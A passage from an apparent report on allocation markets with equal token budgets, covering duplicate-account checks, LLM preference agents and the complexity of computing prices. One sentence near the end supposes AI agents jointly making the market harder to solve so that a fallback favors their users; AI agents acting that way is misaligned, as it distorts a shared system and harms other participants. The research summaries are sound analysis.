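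The loss is just as large when the operator divides computing hours. Suppose everyone wants as many hours as possible, and the operator treats all accounts alike. To ensure that nobody gains by opening a second account, the operator must make two shares among *n* + 1 accounts no larger than one share among *n*. Each new account must therefore cut everyone's share at least in half. One account could get all the hours and two could get half each, but three could get only a quarter each, and ten only 1/512 each. With ten honest people, the operator would have to throw away 98% of the hours.

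The operator can avoid that waste by making people earn their tokens. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) points out that if newcomers start with nothing, someone with ten accounts has to do as much work as someone with one to earn the same number of tokens. But then the budgets are no longer equal, and people who can't work get nothing.

Fake accounts can still help their owners in such a system by making them more likely to be picked for paid work. In the 2012 version of *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern give a formula that shows how quickly the benefit shrinks with each extra account. Suppose Ana has half as many chances to earn a token as to spend one, and stops working whenever she has four. She can pay for 48% of the services she wants. One extra account raises this to 80%, a second to 92% and a third to 97%. A modest cost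 per account would therefore keep most people from opening many. Kash and his coauthors recommend acting early against fake accounts, because each person who opens extra accounts leaves less work for those who don't. Fake accounts can also crash the system. In one of their calculations, the system worked with an average of 10.25 tokens per person, but crashed at 9.5 once a fifth of the people had opened one extra account each.

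A modest registration fee won't stop people from opening extra accounts in an equal-budget market. If an hour of computing is worth $1, Ana's first extra account brings her $98 worth of hours, almost as much as an honest participant's budget is worth. A fee high enough to deter her would take nearly the whole value of everyone's budget and exclude people who couldn't pay it. An operator who wants equal budgets therefore has to check identities.

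### Ways to check identity

Email addresses and phone numbers are too easy to obtain in bulk, and many people can share one internet address. The main alternatives fail in different ways:

| Method | How someone could get two budgets | Who may be left out | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership roll | Being listed as both a student and an employee | Anyone who isn't a member | The organization can see what its members buy |
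| Government identity | Holding papers from two countries | People without papers | Purchases become linked to legal names |
| Biometric scan | A scanner that fails to recognize a returning person | People who can't reach or use a scanner | A leaked scan is hard to replace |
| Social graph | Persuading real people to link to a few fake accounts | Newcomers and people with few contacts | The records show who knows whom |
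| Personhood credential | Enrolling with several issuers | Anyone the issuers can't enroll | Low if the cryptography works |

A membership roll is usually the best choice for a university or company, which already knows its members and meets many of them in person. For the general public, government identity reaches the most people in many countries. However, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions.

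Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people prove they are unique before receiving their first tokens, which they could do through systems such as Worldcoin or BrightID. Worldcoin scans a person's iris and turns it into a code, while BrightID examines a network of social connections. Conitzer and Yokoo explain the idea behind such networks. Ana can easily create fake accounts and link them to each other, but she will struggle to get many real people to link to them. This limits huge attacks, but Ana may still get away with a handful of fake accounts, each of which would give her an extra budget in an equal-budget market.

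A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. The issuer could be a government or a private organization, and could check people's papers, biometrics or social connections when they enroll. The holder can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each service sees a different pseudonym, so the issuer and the services can't use the credential to link their records about a person, even if they cooperate.

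Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single organization controls who counts as a person. That is sensible for a discussion forum, where a few accounts per person do little harm, but it conflicts with equal budgets. Suppose the operator accepts three issuers, and 50 of 100 people enroll with all three while the rest enroll with one. Each person in the first group then gets 1.5% of the tokens, three times the 0.5% that everyone else gets. The operator should accept only one issuer, or require the issuers to check for duplicates among themselves, though either option gives up some of the protection that Adler and colleagues wanted.

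### Rented and stolen identities

Even a perfect check at enrollment doesn't stop Ben from renting his credential to Ana. If he has no use for computing, any payment leaves him better off, and she would pay up to $98 a month. An identity check is therefore better at limiting the number of budgets than at limiting who controls them.

Weak checks are cheap to defeat. Adler and colleagues report that bot operators pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots, and that criminals can buy photos of people holding their passports. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. AI has also weakened remote checks because it can imitate a voice or a face on a video call.

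Requiring people to confirm their identity regularly makes renting a credential harder, because Ana would need Ben's help every time. It also makes a stolen credential useful for less time, but it burdens honest people, especially those who find technology difficult. If lost credentials are too hard to replace, someone who loses a phone also loses their budget, but if replacement is too easy, people can falsely claim a loss to get a second credential. The operator can reduce the harm from false claims by moving the old balance to the new credential and never issuing fresh tokens with it.

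### Early deployments

Worldcoin, the largest system of this kind for which Adler and colleagues found public figures, announced 6 million signups in July 2024, less than one person in a thousand worldwide. Some governments had restricted its data collection, saying it broke local laws, though a few later lifted their restrictions. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. The government of British Columbia was issuing a similar credential, and the European Union was developing digital identity wallets.

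Credentials can also link agents to people. Adler and colleagues propose that an agent could prove it represents a real person, or that several agents represent the same person, without revealing who that person is. An identifier for the agent alone isn't enough. For temporary agents, Tomašev and colleagues recommend one type that is derived directly from a cryptographic key and needs no registration, so Ana could create thousands.

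### Keeping the budget with the person

All of a person's agents share one budget, so each agent should hold only permission to spend from it. If Ana has 100 tokens and two agents that each bid 80, the operator should set aside 80 tokens for the first bid and reject the second. Under central reporting, Ana needs to choose one agent to submit her preferences, since two agents might send conflicting reports.

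Ana must also be able to dismiss an agent without losing her tokens. When she withdraws its permission, the operator should cancel its open bids and return the tokens set aside for them. Completed purchases should stand, because other people's allocations depend on them, but the goods should go to Ana's account. If the company that runs the agent held her tokens instead, she could lose any she had left when she stopped using that company.

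People without an agent could spend their tokens through a short form or a staff member who enters their choices. Some will still not respond. If the goods are finely divisible, the operator can set aside an equal share of everything for each of these people and run the market for the rest. In a market of 100 people, each person who doesn't respond would get 1% of the hours and 1% of the priority slots. Nobody who takes part would envy them, because any participant could buy the same bundle with exactly one budget. With whole items, the operator could reuse a person's last report if they agreed to this beforehand.

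Children and adults who can't manage their own affairs may need guardians. If Carla is her father's guardian, she may legitimately control two budgets, but the operator should keep his tokens separate from hers and deliver what they buy for his use. A care home that acts for 40 residents needs closer supervision, because its staff could spend all 40 budgets on the home. The operator should ask for proof of each guardianship and let someone outside the home review the purchases.

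### Signs of duplicate accounts

The most useful evidence is where the goods go, since a fake budget doesn't help Ana until the goods it buys reach her. The operator should look for accounts whose computing hours all serve the same project. Other warning signs are more accounts than eligible people, a burst of registrations just before the operator issues tokens, and many credentials renewed on the same device.

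Accounts that win items and never collect them are also suspicious. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder who uses one name to win an item she doesn't want, in order to lower the price of the item she does want, and then abandons that name without paying. In a token market, a bidder who abandons an account loses only tokens she got for free.

Similar reports are weaker evidence that one person has claimed several budgets. Thousands of people may use the same AI assistant, which could describe their preferences similarly and submit them at the same second. Family members may share an internet connection, and guardians control several accounts for good reason. When the operator sees a suspicious pattern, it should therefore check identities before taking anything away.

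The operator doesn't have to check everyone. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes looking at the reports first, then checking only whether certain groups of them came from different people. In a pseudo-market, for example, the operator could skip accounts that received only free items.

Random checks can also work, but only with a serious penalty. Suppose the operator asks randomly chosen account holders to appear in person each month, and fake accounts always fail. If Ana would lose only that month's hours if caught, the operator would have to check about half of all accounts to make one extra account not worth having. If it also suspended her for the next 12 months, checking 8% would be enough. But the suspension works only if she can't enroll again under another name, and people need a way to appeal mistaken suspensions.

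## Finding out what each person wants

With 20 different items for sale, a person could receive any of about a million bundles, and each further item doubles the number. Budish and Kessler (2016) report in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* that a Wharton student can have hundreds of millions of possible schedules in a semester. Nobody can rank them all, so people describe their wishes in a shorter form and software uses that description to rank the bundles. A wrong description can leave people with things they don't want, even when everyone tries to be honest.

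### Reporting languages

A *reporting language* is the set of statements that a mechanism lets people make about their preferences. In the simplest one, people give each item a score, and the software adds up the scores.

Suppose Ana has 100 tokens and needs a processor and a block of memory. Together they are worth 100 to her, but either one alone is useless. A dataset would be worth 40. If she can only score single items, she might give the processor and the memory 50 each and the dataset 40. The processor costs 60 tokens, the memory 70 and the dataset 80, so she can afford only one item. The solver buys her the processor or the memory, which she can't use without the other. If she had scored both at zero, she would have got the dataset, but then the solver would have no reason to buy her the pair even when it was cheap.

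The pair adjustments in Course Match solve this, because Ana can score the processor and the memory at zero and add 100 for getting both. But adjustments quickly become tedious. If any one of ten similar datasets would do, she needs 45 adjustments, one for each pair. Scores and pair adjustments can't express some preferences at all, such as wanting at least one class on every day from Monday to Thursday. Wharton's committee considered allowing adjustments for larger sets of courses but decided that students would find them too complicated.

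Bichler and colleagues describe how the Technical University of Munich avoids scores. It ranks timetables based on a few settings, and students can then change both the settings and the ranking. This works because the students are choosing between tutorial groups for the same classes, so they care mostly about when the groups meet. It would be little help in choosing between different subjects, such as marketing and finance.

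### How accurately students reported their preferences

Budish and Kessler's experiment at Wharton in late 2011 tested this reporting language as well as the mechanism. The 132 MBA students who took part used both A-CEEI and the old points auction to choose from 25 real courses for the coming spring, with three to five seats in each. They had ten minutes to enter their scores and adjustments for A-CEEI. Afterwards, they chose the schedule they preferred from each of up to 19 pairs. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, because comparing two schedules is much easier than scoring 25 courses.

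The scores contradicted the direct choices in 15.6% of comparisons, and in 7.9% of those in which the student felt strongly. About three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction. Most contradictions were fairly small: in the median case, the chosen schedule had scored 13% lower than the rejected one.

Not all of these were reporting mistakes, since even a perfect report wouldn't have predicted every choice. The students compared their own A-CEEI and auction schedules twice, at the start and end of the questions, and 17 of the 115 whose schedules differed changed their answer. They had no option to rate the two as equally good, so some of the 17 probably liked both about equally.

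Students were better at ordering courses than at saying how much they liked them. The order alone shows that a schedule with a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favorite courses is better than one with the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. But it doesn't show whether the top two courses plus the eighth, ninth and tenth are better than the third through seventh. When a comparison depended on the size of the scores, as in the second example, a contradiction was 21 percentage points more likely. Students also scored only half the courses on average, and the median student made no adjustments.

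The table shows what the mistakes cost. It leaves out students for whom neither mechanism did better.

| | A-CEEI did better | Auction did better |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred schedule, by direct choices | 56 students | 42 students |
| Preferred schedule, by reported scores | 79 students | 35 students |
| Less envy, by direct choices | 40 students | 23 students |
| Less envy, by reported scores | 35 students | 4 students |

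The rows based on reported scores suggest how A-CEEI might have done if the reports had been perfect. They probably overstate its advantage, because the solver chose the A-CEEI schedules using those same scores. The advantage was much smaller when measured by direct choices. If the mechanisms had been equally good, a result at least as favorable to A-CEEI as 56 to 42 would have occurred about 9% of the time. The evidence on envy is stronger, with a corresponding figure of about 2%.

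The students had nothing at stake and little time, so they may report more carefully in real life. In response to the results, Wharton trained students in how to choose their scores and lengthened the list of top-ranked schedules that the software shows them. The list in the experiment had only ten schedules, which is little help to a student who can't afford any of them.

### Asking better questions

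*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) adds a round of questions to Course Match, each asking which of two schedules a student prefers. The software first trains a small neural network on the student's scores to predict the value of any schedule. It also calculates rough prices to avoid asking about schedules the student can't afford.

The software then picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that it hasn't asked about yet, and finds its place among those the student has already ranked. If there are seven of these, it first asks the student to compare the new schedule with the fourth. If the student prefers the new one, it must also be better than the three ranked below the fourth, so the next question is about the second. Three questions are enough to place the new schedule among all seven. Ranking ten schedules this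 way takes at most 25 questions and shows which schedule the student prefers in each of the 45 pairs. The software retrains the network each time it places a schedule.

In an example from the paper, a student wants two of four courses and can afford any pair except A and B. Small errors in the scores lead to the wrong pair, and two questions correct them:

| | A | B | C | D | Best affordable pair by these numbers | True value of that pair |
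|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | A and C | 135 |
| Reported scores | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | B and D | 110 |
| After the student prefers A and D to B and D | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | A and D | 125 |
| After the student prefers A and C to A and D | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | A and C | 135 |

Soumalias and colleagues tested the method on simulated students who made mistakes about as often as real Wharton students. In the next table, 100% is the average value students would get if the solver used their true preferences.

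| | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 76.5% | 30.3% |
| Course Match | 79.3% | 41.5% |
| Course Match with 10 random questions | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| Course Match with 10 chosen questions | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| Course Match with 20 chosen questions | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Course Match without reporting mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |

For the average student, ten good questions helped about three times as much as replacing random serial dictatorship with Course Match. An operator with limited time should therefore probably improve the reports before refining the mechanism. The last row also suggests that the language itself does little harm if people use it correctly, though real preferences may be more complicated than simulated ones.

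The questions are optional. When one simulated student answered ten and nobody else answered any, that student preferred the new schedule in 78.5% of cases and the old one in 10.4%. The results were almost the same when everyone else answered too, so the benefit doesn't depend on others not answering. But the simulated students never answered a question wrongly. In later work, some of the same researchers report that the method loses half its benefit if students get 16% of the answers wrong.

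### Letting a language model answer

Even ten questions may be too many in a market that runs every day. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, ask students to describe what they want once, in ordinary language, and have a language model answer the questions for them. A student might write that they want their classes close together, their labs in the morning, and only one of two courses that cover the same material.

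The language model then compares about 300 pairs of schedules. For each pair, it lists the courses, notes which wishes each schedule satisfies, looks for courses that complement or duplicate each other, and then chooses. Its choices agreed with the student's true preferences 72% of the time with these steps, compared with 60% without them.

This many wrong answers could badly distort what the network learns. Let *p* be the probability that the network gave to an answer before seeing it. The usual training penalty is −log *p*, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a very unlikely answer can change the network a lot. Soumalias and colleagues use a penalty of the form (1 − *p*<sup>q</sup>)/*q*, with *q* between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1/*q*. They prove that the student's true preferences minimize the training penalty as long as the language model is right more than half the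 time.

Compared with using students' scores alone, one description raised the value of their schedules by 19.3%, and twenty questions answered by the students themselves raised it by 14.2%. With the usual penalty, the language model's answers added only 8.3%. About a quarter of the students got a worse schedule than before.

The proof offers less protection than it seems to. When the researchers replaced the language model's answers with ones containing random errors, 60% accuracy raised the value of the schedules by only 4% and 55% accuracy lowered it by 14%, though they hadn't retuned the method for these cases. At 70% accuracy, the gain was 26.5%, more than the real language model achieved at 72%. A likely reason is that a language model that misunderstands a wish gets every question about it wrong, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

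The students in this test were also simulated. A second language model wrote their descriptions from a list of their true values, so the students couldn't forget or be unsure of what they wanted. Every course had unlimited seats, so students didn't compete for places, and the test measured how well the software chose for one student at a time. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) report a similar saving for auctions of bundles in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*. Their method needed a fifth as many questions as older methods, but this was also in a test environment.

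The language models made more mistakes when a choice depended on numerical trade-offs. Newer models should do better, and OpenAI's o1 exceeded 80% accuracy in a short pilot. But no model can account for a wish that the person left out.

### Tests with real people

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how much people leave out of their instructions to an AI agent. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of money lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. Real money depended on the results. The agent predicted 74% of a person's later choices when it saw only the 13 choices, 71% when it saw only the instructions, and 65% when it knew nothing about the person.

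Two well-chosen past choices were as useful as the instructions people wrote. Those instructions fell short mainly because of what people put in them, since instructions that an AI wrote from the same 13 choices did almost as well as the choices themselves. People were also poor at judging which agent suited them. When one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance.

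Choices between lotteries are exactly the information the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism requires, but they are much simpler than choices between bundles. The gap between 71% and 74% is small, and about a quarter of people did better with instructions, so it seems sensible to collect a few choices as well as a description. The operator should also check what an agent does when the two conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 then followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%, so the same person could get different bundles depending on which agent represents them.

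In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied 12 people in Britain who each helped build an agent to represent them on household energy. They corrected the agent's description of them, tested the agent on three questions, and revised it where it went wrong. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But on a new set of questions, some agents gave the same answer as their person every time, and others almost never did. The agents were more alike than the people were, and they never chose "neither". The agents tended to approve of charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, while several people objected that they might need the car.

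Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and some may have changed their minds between the interview and the later questions. But if agents make people look more alike, a pseudo-market loses much of its purpose. In the first example of hours and slots, Ana valued an hour at two slots and Ben valued it at one. If both agents reported one and a half, the solver could split everything in half. Ana would then get 150 instead of 200, and Ben would gain nothing.

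### Checking an agent before it spends

Fell's results show why a person's approval isn't enough. The operator should also ask people to make some choices that the agent never sees, then compare those choices with the agent's predictions. The most useful choices are between bundles the person might get. Budish and Kessler, for example, had students compare their schedules with the ones they would have received with budgets 10% or 30% larger or smaller.

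The score should be compared with how well an agent does without knowing anything about the person, since 70% accuracy means little if an agent with no information would get 65%. It should also be compared with how often people give the same answer when they see a question twice. A short test measures one person's agent only roughly. With 20 questions, an agent that is right 75% of the time could easily get anywhere from 12 to 18 right. Such a test can catch a very bad agent, and pooling many people's results can show which kind of agent is more accurate.

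People should also see the final bundle before it becomes binding, next to one or two others within their budget. In a survey of 289 American adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people were often happy to let an agent do most of the work if they kept some oversight or the final say. But human control can reduce the gains. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that 243 participants in bargaining games preferred agents that only gave advice, but groups' total gains were highest when agents acted alone, because people weakened or ignored good suggestions. The paper recommends a veto window, in which the agent's decision stands unless the person objects in time.

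When a central solver computes the allocation, it is too late for a person to reject their bundle after the final prices are set, because other people's bundles depend on it. The operator could instead show each person a provisional bundle, let them correct their reports, and run the solver once more. But this would also give a preview of the prices to anyone who wants to misreport.

Spending limits work better with live bidding than with central reporting. Ana could require her agent to ask her before spending more than 20 tokens. She could also forbid it to buy a processor before it has secured the memory. Under central reporting, a cap on the price of a single item can bring back envy, because the cap may keep Ana from getting a bundle that she wanted and could have afforded.

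The operator should check whether agents represent some groups less accurately than others. If Ben's agent spends 30 of his 100 tokens on things he doesn't want, he is little better off than someone with a budget of 70. At Wharton, contradictions were about four percentage points less common among students with above-average grades, though the evidence was weak. *Agentic Interactions* reports that people differ in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their aims. Gender and personality helped explain how well people's agents did, even though the agents had no information about either.

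Asking people with inaccurate agents more questions is better than giving them extra tokens, which would reward anyone who wrote poor instructions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of human answers among people when AI predicts the rest. In tests that prioritized a chosen group and people whom the AI predicted badly, human answers to 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between using only AI answers and using only true ones. An operator who can ask 100 people a total of 1,000 questions could therefore ask everyone a few first, then use most of the questions on the people whose agents are least accurate.

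## Computing the prices

After people report what they want, the operator has to find prices at which their purchases add up to the supply. A laptop can do this for finely divisible goods with additive values. Finding prices for lottery shares and bundles of whole items is much harder in theory, although solvers have worked well on real course data.

### Divisible goods

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who were studying betting pools, reduced finding the prices to a single maximization problem. The *Eisenberg–Gale program* divides the goods to maximize the sum of *B* log *u* over all people, where *B* is a person's budget and *u* is the value of the bundle they receive. When budgets are equal, this is the same as maximizing the product of everyone's values.

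The program's solution determines the prices, even though they don't appear in the program itself. If Ana gets slightly more of a good that she values at *v* per unit, her term in the sum rises by *Bv*/*u* per unit. At the maximum, this rate is the same for everyone who receives the good and no higher for anyone who doesn't. Otherwise, the operator could increase the sum by moving some of the good from one person to another. The shared rate is the good's *multiplier*, the amount that one more unit of supply would add to the sum.

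The multiplier serves as a price, *p*. Each good in Ana's bundle gives her *v*/*p* = *u*/*B* of value per token, and no other good gives more, so she couldn't spend her tokens better. Her bundle costs exactly her budget, because multiplying each good's price, *Bv*/*u*, by its quantity and adding up the results gives *B* × *u*/*u* = *B*. These are the conditions for an equilibrium.

In the first example, Ana valued an hour at 2 and a slot at 1, and Ben valued each at 1. The table shows what one more unit would add to each person's term. The price of each good is the higher of the two figures, which matches the price found earlier.

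| Budgets (Ana / Ben) | Ana's gain from an hour / a slot | Ben's gain from an hour / a slot | Price of an hour / a slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 180 / 20 | 4/3 / 2/3 | 2/3 / 2/3 | 4/3 / 2/3 |

The sum has no local maximum below its overall maximum, so software that keeps making small improvements will approach the overall maximum. There are also *polynomial-time* algorithms, called "fast" in the rest of this section, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme*). Each person gets the same value at every maximum, so the operator cannot favor anyone by choosing among them.

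The method fails if people can use only a limited amount of a good. Suppose both budgets are 100 and Ana has no use for more than 50 hours. The program gives her 50 hours and 25 slots, worth 125, and gives Ben the rest, also worth 125. Both multipliers are 0.8, so Ana's bundle costs only 60 tokens, and she would want to spend the other 40 on more slots. In the true equilibrium, both prices are 1 and Ana gets 50 hours and 50 slots. The proof that she spends her whole budget depends on twice as much of everything being worth twice as much to her, which is false when she can use only 50 hours.

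### Why lottery shares are harder

The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism differs from the simple divisible market only in that each person's chances must add up to one. Chen and colleagues point out that this small change greatly affects the computation.

Suppose a rule raises the price of anything with too many takers and lowers the price of anything with too few. An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of this rule, meaning a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. Mathematicians can prove that a fixed point exists without finding it.

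*PPAD* is a class of problems that includes finding approximate fixed points. Its problems resemble a maze of corridors without junctions. Someone who starts at a dead end and keeps walking must reach another dead end, which is the solution. But a short description can define a maze with an enormous number of rooms, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and *PPAD-complete* if it also belongs to PPAD.

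*FIXP* is the corresponding class for exact fixed points of functions built from ordinary arithmetic, maximums and minimums. Exact answers may be irrational numbers, which can't be written as fractions. Yan and Liu found a lottery market with only five people and five items in which every value is 0, ½ or 1, but every equilibrium has an irrational price.

*Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* proves that finding an exact Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium is FIXP-complete, and therefore as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. Finding only the lotteries, without the prices, is no easier.

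An operator could accept an approximate equilibrium. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an error of ε means each person may spend up to 1 + ε tokens and may get a lottery worth up to ε less than the best one they could buy with 1 token. Everyone still receives exactly one item.

| Permitted error | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | FIXP-complete |
| Shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* people | PPAD-complete |
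| Some small fixed amount | PPAD-hard |
| Slightly above 0.0755 | A fast algorithm exists |

Chen and colleagues proved the second row. Braverman and colleagues' proof of the third relies on the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2015. It concerns circuits whose wires can form loops. The task is to assign a value between 0 and 1 to every point in the circuit so that each gate's output is approximately right for its inputs. This was already known to be PPAD-hard, and the conjecture says that it remains hard even if a small fraction of the gates can give completely wrong outputs. The proof needs this stronger claim because a market can simulate such a circuit, but a fixed error for each person can add up and make some gates' outputs completely wrong.

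An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*, dated September 25, 2026. The proof was part of a large release that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on October 6, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means the translated problem is only slightly larger than the original. Together with Braverman and colleagues' work, the proof rules out a fast algorithm for every fixed error unless all of PPAD is easy.

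The theorem also applies to divisible goods when each person can use only a limited amount of each good. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles and the Need for a PCP Theorem for PPAD*, show that if the conjecture holds, computing prices for such markets is PPAD-hard at some fixed error, even with equal budgets. An operator should therefore check whether people's values are additive before relying on the Eisenberg–Gale program.

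### What the fast approximation guarantees

*Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* also gives the algorithm in the last row of the table. An earlier version guaranteed an error of at most 1/e, or about 0.37. It replaced each person with copies who considered every item either acceptable or useless, then combined the copies' lotteries. The newer version gives items weights that depend on the lotteries people receive, and it lowers that limit to 0.0755 plus any small amount the operator chooses. Choosing a smaller amount makes the computation take longer.

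If people rate items from 0 to 100, everyone gets a lottery within about 7.6 points of the best one their budget could buy. This gap doesn't grow with the number of people. In large markets where all the values are random, the average person gets a value of at least about 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.5 from an equal lottery.

The guarantee against envy becomes weaker, though. Ben might have spent 1.0755 tokens, so Ana could have afforded only 93% of his lottery, with the free item making up the rest. Her own lottery might also be worth 0.0755 less to her than the best one she could afford. In the worst case, she values Ben's lottery at almost 0.15 more than hers, which is a large gap for a market chosen to prevent envy.

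Braverman and colleagues explain that approximate solutions can also give a small fraction of the goods to people who have no use for them, because each person may spend a little of their budget badly. If the solver is not allowed to assign anyone a useless item with a positive price, the problem is PPAD-hard at some fixed error, even without assuming the circuit conjecture.

### Lottery markets with fast solutions

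Restricting what people can report may remove the difficulty. Vazirani and Yannakakis found a fast exact algorithm for cases where each person divides the items into two groups, such as "good" and "bad", and is indifferent within each group. But according to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026), the problem is hard with three levels, even when everyone has to use the same three values. An operator who lets people answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" therefore has no guarantee of a fast solution.

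Panageas and colleagues find another easy case, which suits operators who treat lottery shares as shares of time. Each person can have one value for each day they need on a machine and a lower value for any further days on it. The number of days they need can differ between machines. Ana might need ten days a month on one machine and five on another, and value any extra day on either at a fifth as much. With three levels of value, the problem becomes hard again.

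Alaei, Jalaly Khalilabadi and Tardos gave fast exact algorithms for markets with a small, fixed number of types of people or items. This covers many practical cases, such as a data center with a thousand bookings, each for the morning, afternoon or night, which has only three types of item however many people want them.

Another option is to maximize the product of everyone's values without using prices, subject to each person getting one item. In the booking example with Ana, Ben and Carla, this gives the same lotteries as the market. In general, the outcome is efficient, and nobody values another person's lottery at more than twice their own. Panageas and colleagues note that fast algorithms come very close to this guarantee. Finding a lottery that is efficient and completely envy-free is PPAD-complete even without prices.

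A factor of two allows some odd results. Suppose Ana values a new machine at 1 and an old one at 0.8, while Ben values them at 1 and 0. Maximizing the product of their expected values always gives Ben the new machine, although Ana would prefer it too. If Ana's agent reported the same preference as 1 and 0, each person would get a half chance of the new machine. The Hylland–Zeckhauser market gives them half each in both cases, because its result depends only on how people compare lotteries. An operator who uses the product has to decide what a value of zero means.

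### Bundles of whole items

Budish proved that A-CEEI prices exist, but the proof doesn't provide a fast way to find them. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proved that finding prices with the clearing error in Budish's theorem is PPAD-complete for some small gap between budgets. If the circuit conjecture is true, it is also PPAD-complete to choose both prices and budgets so that the clearing error is low and the budgets are nearly as equal as possible.

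Real course markets have turned out to be much easier. In *Practical Algorithms and Experimentally Validated Incentives for Equilibrium-based Fair Division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao, Othman and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm that alternates between changing prices and making tiny changes to budgets:

1. Choose starting prices and slightly unequal budgets.
2. For each person, list the bundles they would buy if their budget were a tiny bit larger or smaller.
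3. Use an integer program to pick one bundle from each list, so that the number of takers for each item is as close as possible to the number of copies.
4. If everything matches, stop and give each person a budget at which they would buy the chosen bundle.
5. Otherwise, raise the prices of items with too many takers, lower the prices of items with too few, and return to step 2.

An integer program is an optimization problem whose answers must be whole numbers. The one in step 3 can also include a constraint that discourages misreporting.

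A small example shows why the budget changes matter. Ana, Ben and Carla have 100 tokens each and need one machine each. There are two new machines and one old one, and everyone prefers a new one. Both kinds start at 50 tokens. With each change, a kind's price rises by 10 tokens for every buyer beyond the supply, or falls by 10 for every machine without a buyer. After five changes, a new machine costs 100 tokens and the old one is free.

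All three people still want a new machine. If the operator could change only prices, the next price would be 110. Nobody could afford a new machine, and all three people would ask for the old one. The price of a new machine would then fall to 90, everyone would switch back, and the cycle would repeat. But if budgets can change by 1 token, one person's budget can fall to 99 when the price is 100. That person takes the old machine, and the market clears. The operator should draw lots to decide whose budget falls.

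On real course data, the algorithm was several orders of magnitude faster than the older solver, which had needed 48 hours at Wharton in spring 2014. It also reached a clearing error of zero, so Wharton's two repair stages would be unnecessary.

No algorithm can always do this, because in some markets, such as Budish's example with four courses, no prices fill every course exactly. So the operator still needs a rule for courses that are too full.

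### What hardness means in practice

Hardness results are about the worst case. Researchers prove them by building markets in which people's tastes imitate the gates of a circuit, and there is no reason to expect students choosing courses to have such tastes. The results also describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the market, so they don't show that prices for a market of 100 people are too hard to compute.

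An operator shouldn't promise exact prices by a certain hour. It should test the solver on past reports, set a time limit, and announce in advance what happens if the search fails, such as using the best prices found so far or switching to a simpler mechanism. The fallback matters more when AI agents write the reports, because a group of agents might be able to make the market harder to solve on purpose if the fallback would favor the people they represent.

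More capable AI will probably find better search methods for the markets that operators face. But no AI system can find a fast method for every lottery market unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. So far, AI has helped prove such limits. OpenAI's proof is one example, and Panageas and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to simplify and calibrate the artificial markets in their proof.

AI can also improve an algorithm without making a hard problem easy. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a new method for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. This is similar to finding a bundle that uses up a budget. For *n* numbers, the new method takes about 2<sup>0.49*n*</sup> steps, while the classic one takes about 2<sup>0.5*n*</sup>. With 100 numbers, that is about half a quadrillion steps instead of a quadrillion.

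### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Prices are much easier to check than to find. In a market with divisible goods and additive values, Ana can divide her value for each good by its price and confirm that she received only goods with the highest ratio. Someone also has to confirm that the allocations add up to the supply.

For lottery shares, finding one person's best lottery at given prices is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The operator can simplify the check by giving each person two numbers, α and μ, where α is at least zero and, for every item, α times the price plus μ is at least the person's value for the item. An affordable lottery costs at most 1 token and its probabilities add up to one, so it can't be worth more than α + μ to that person.

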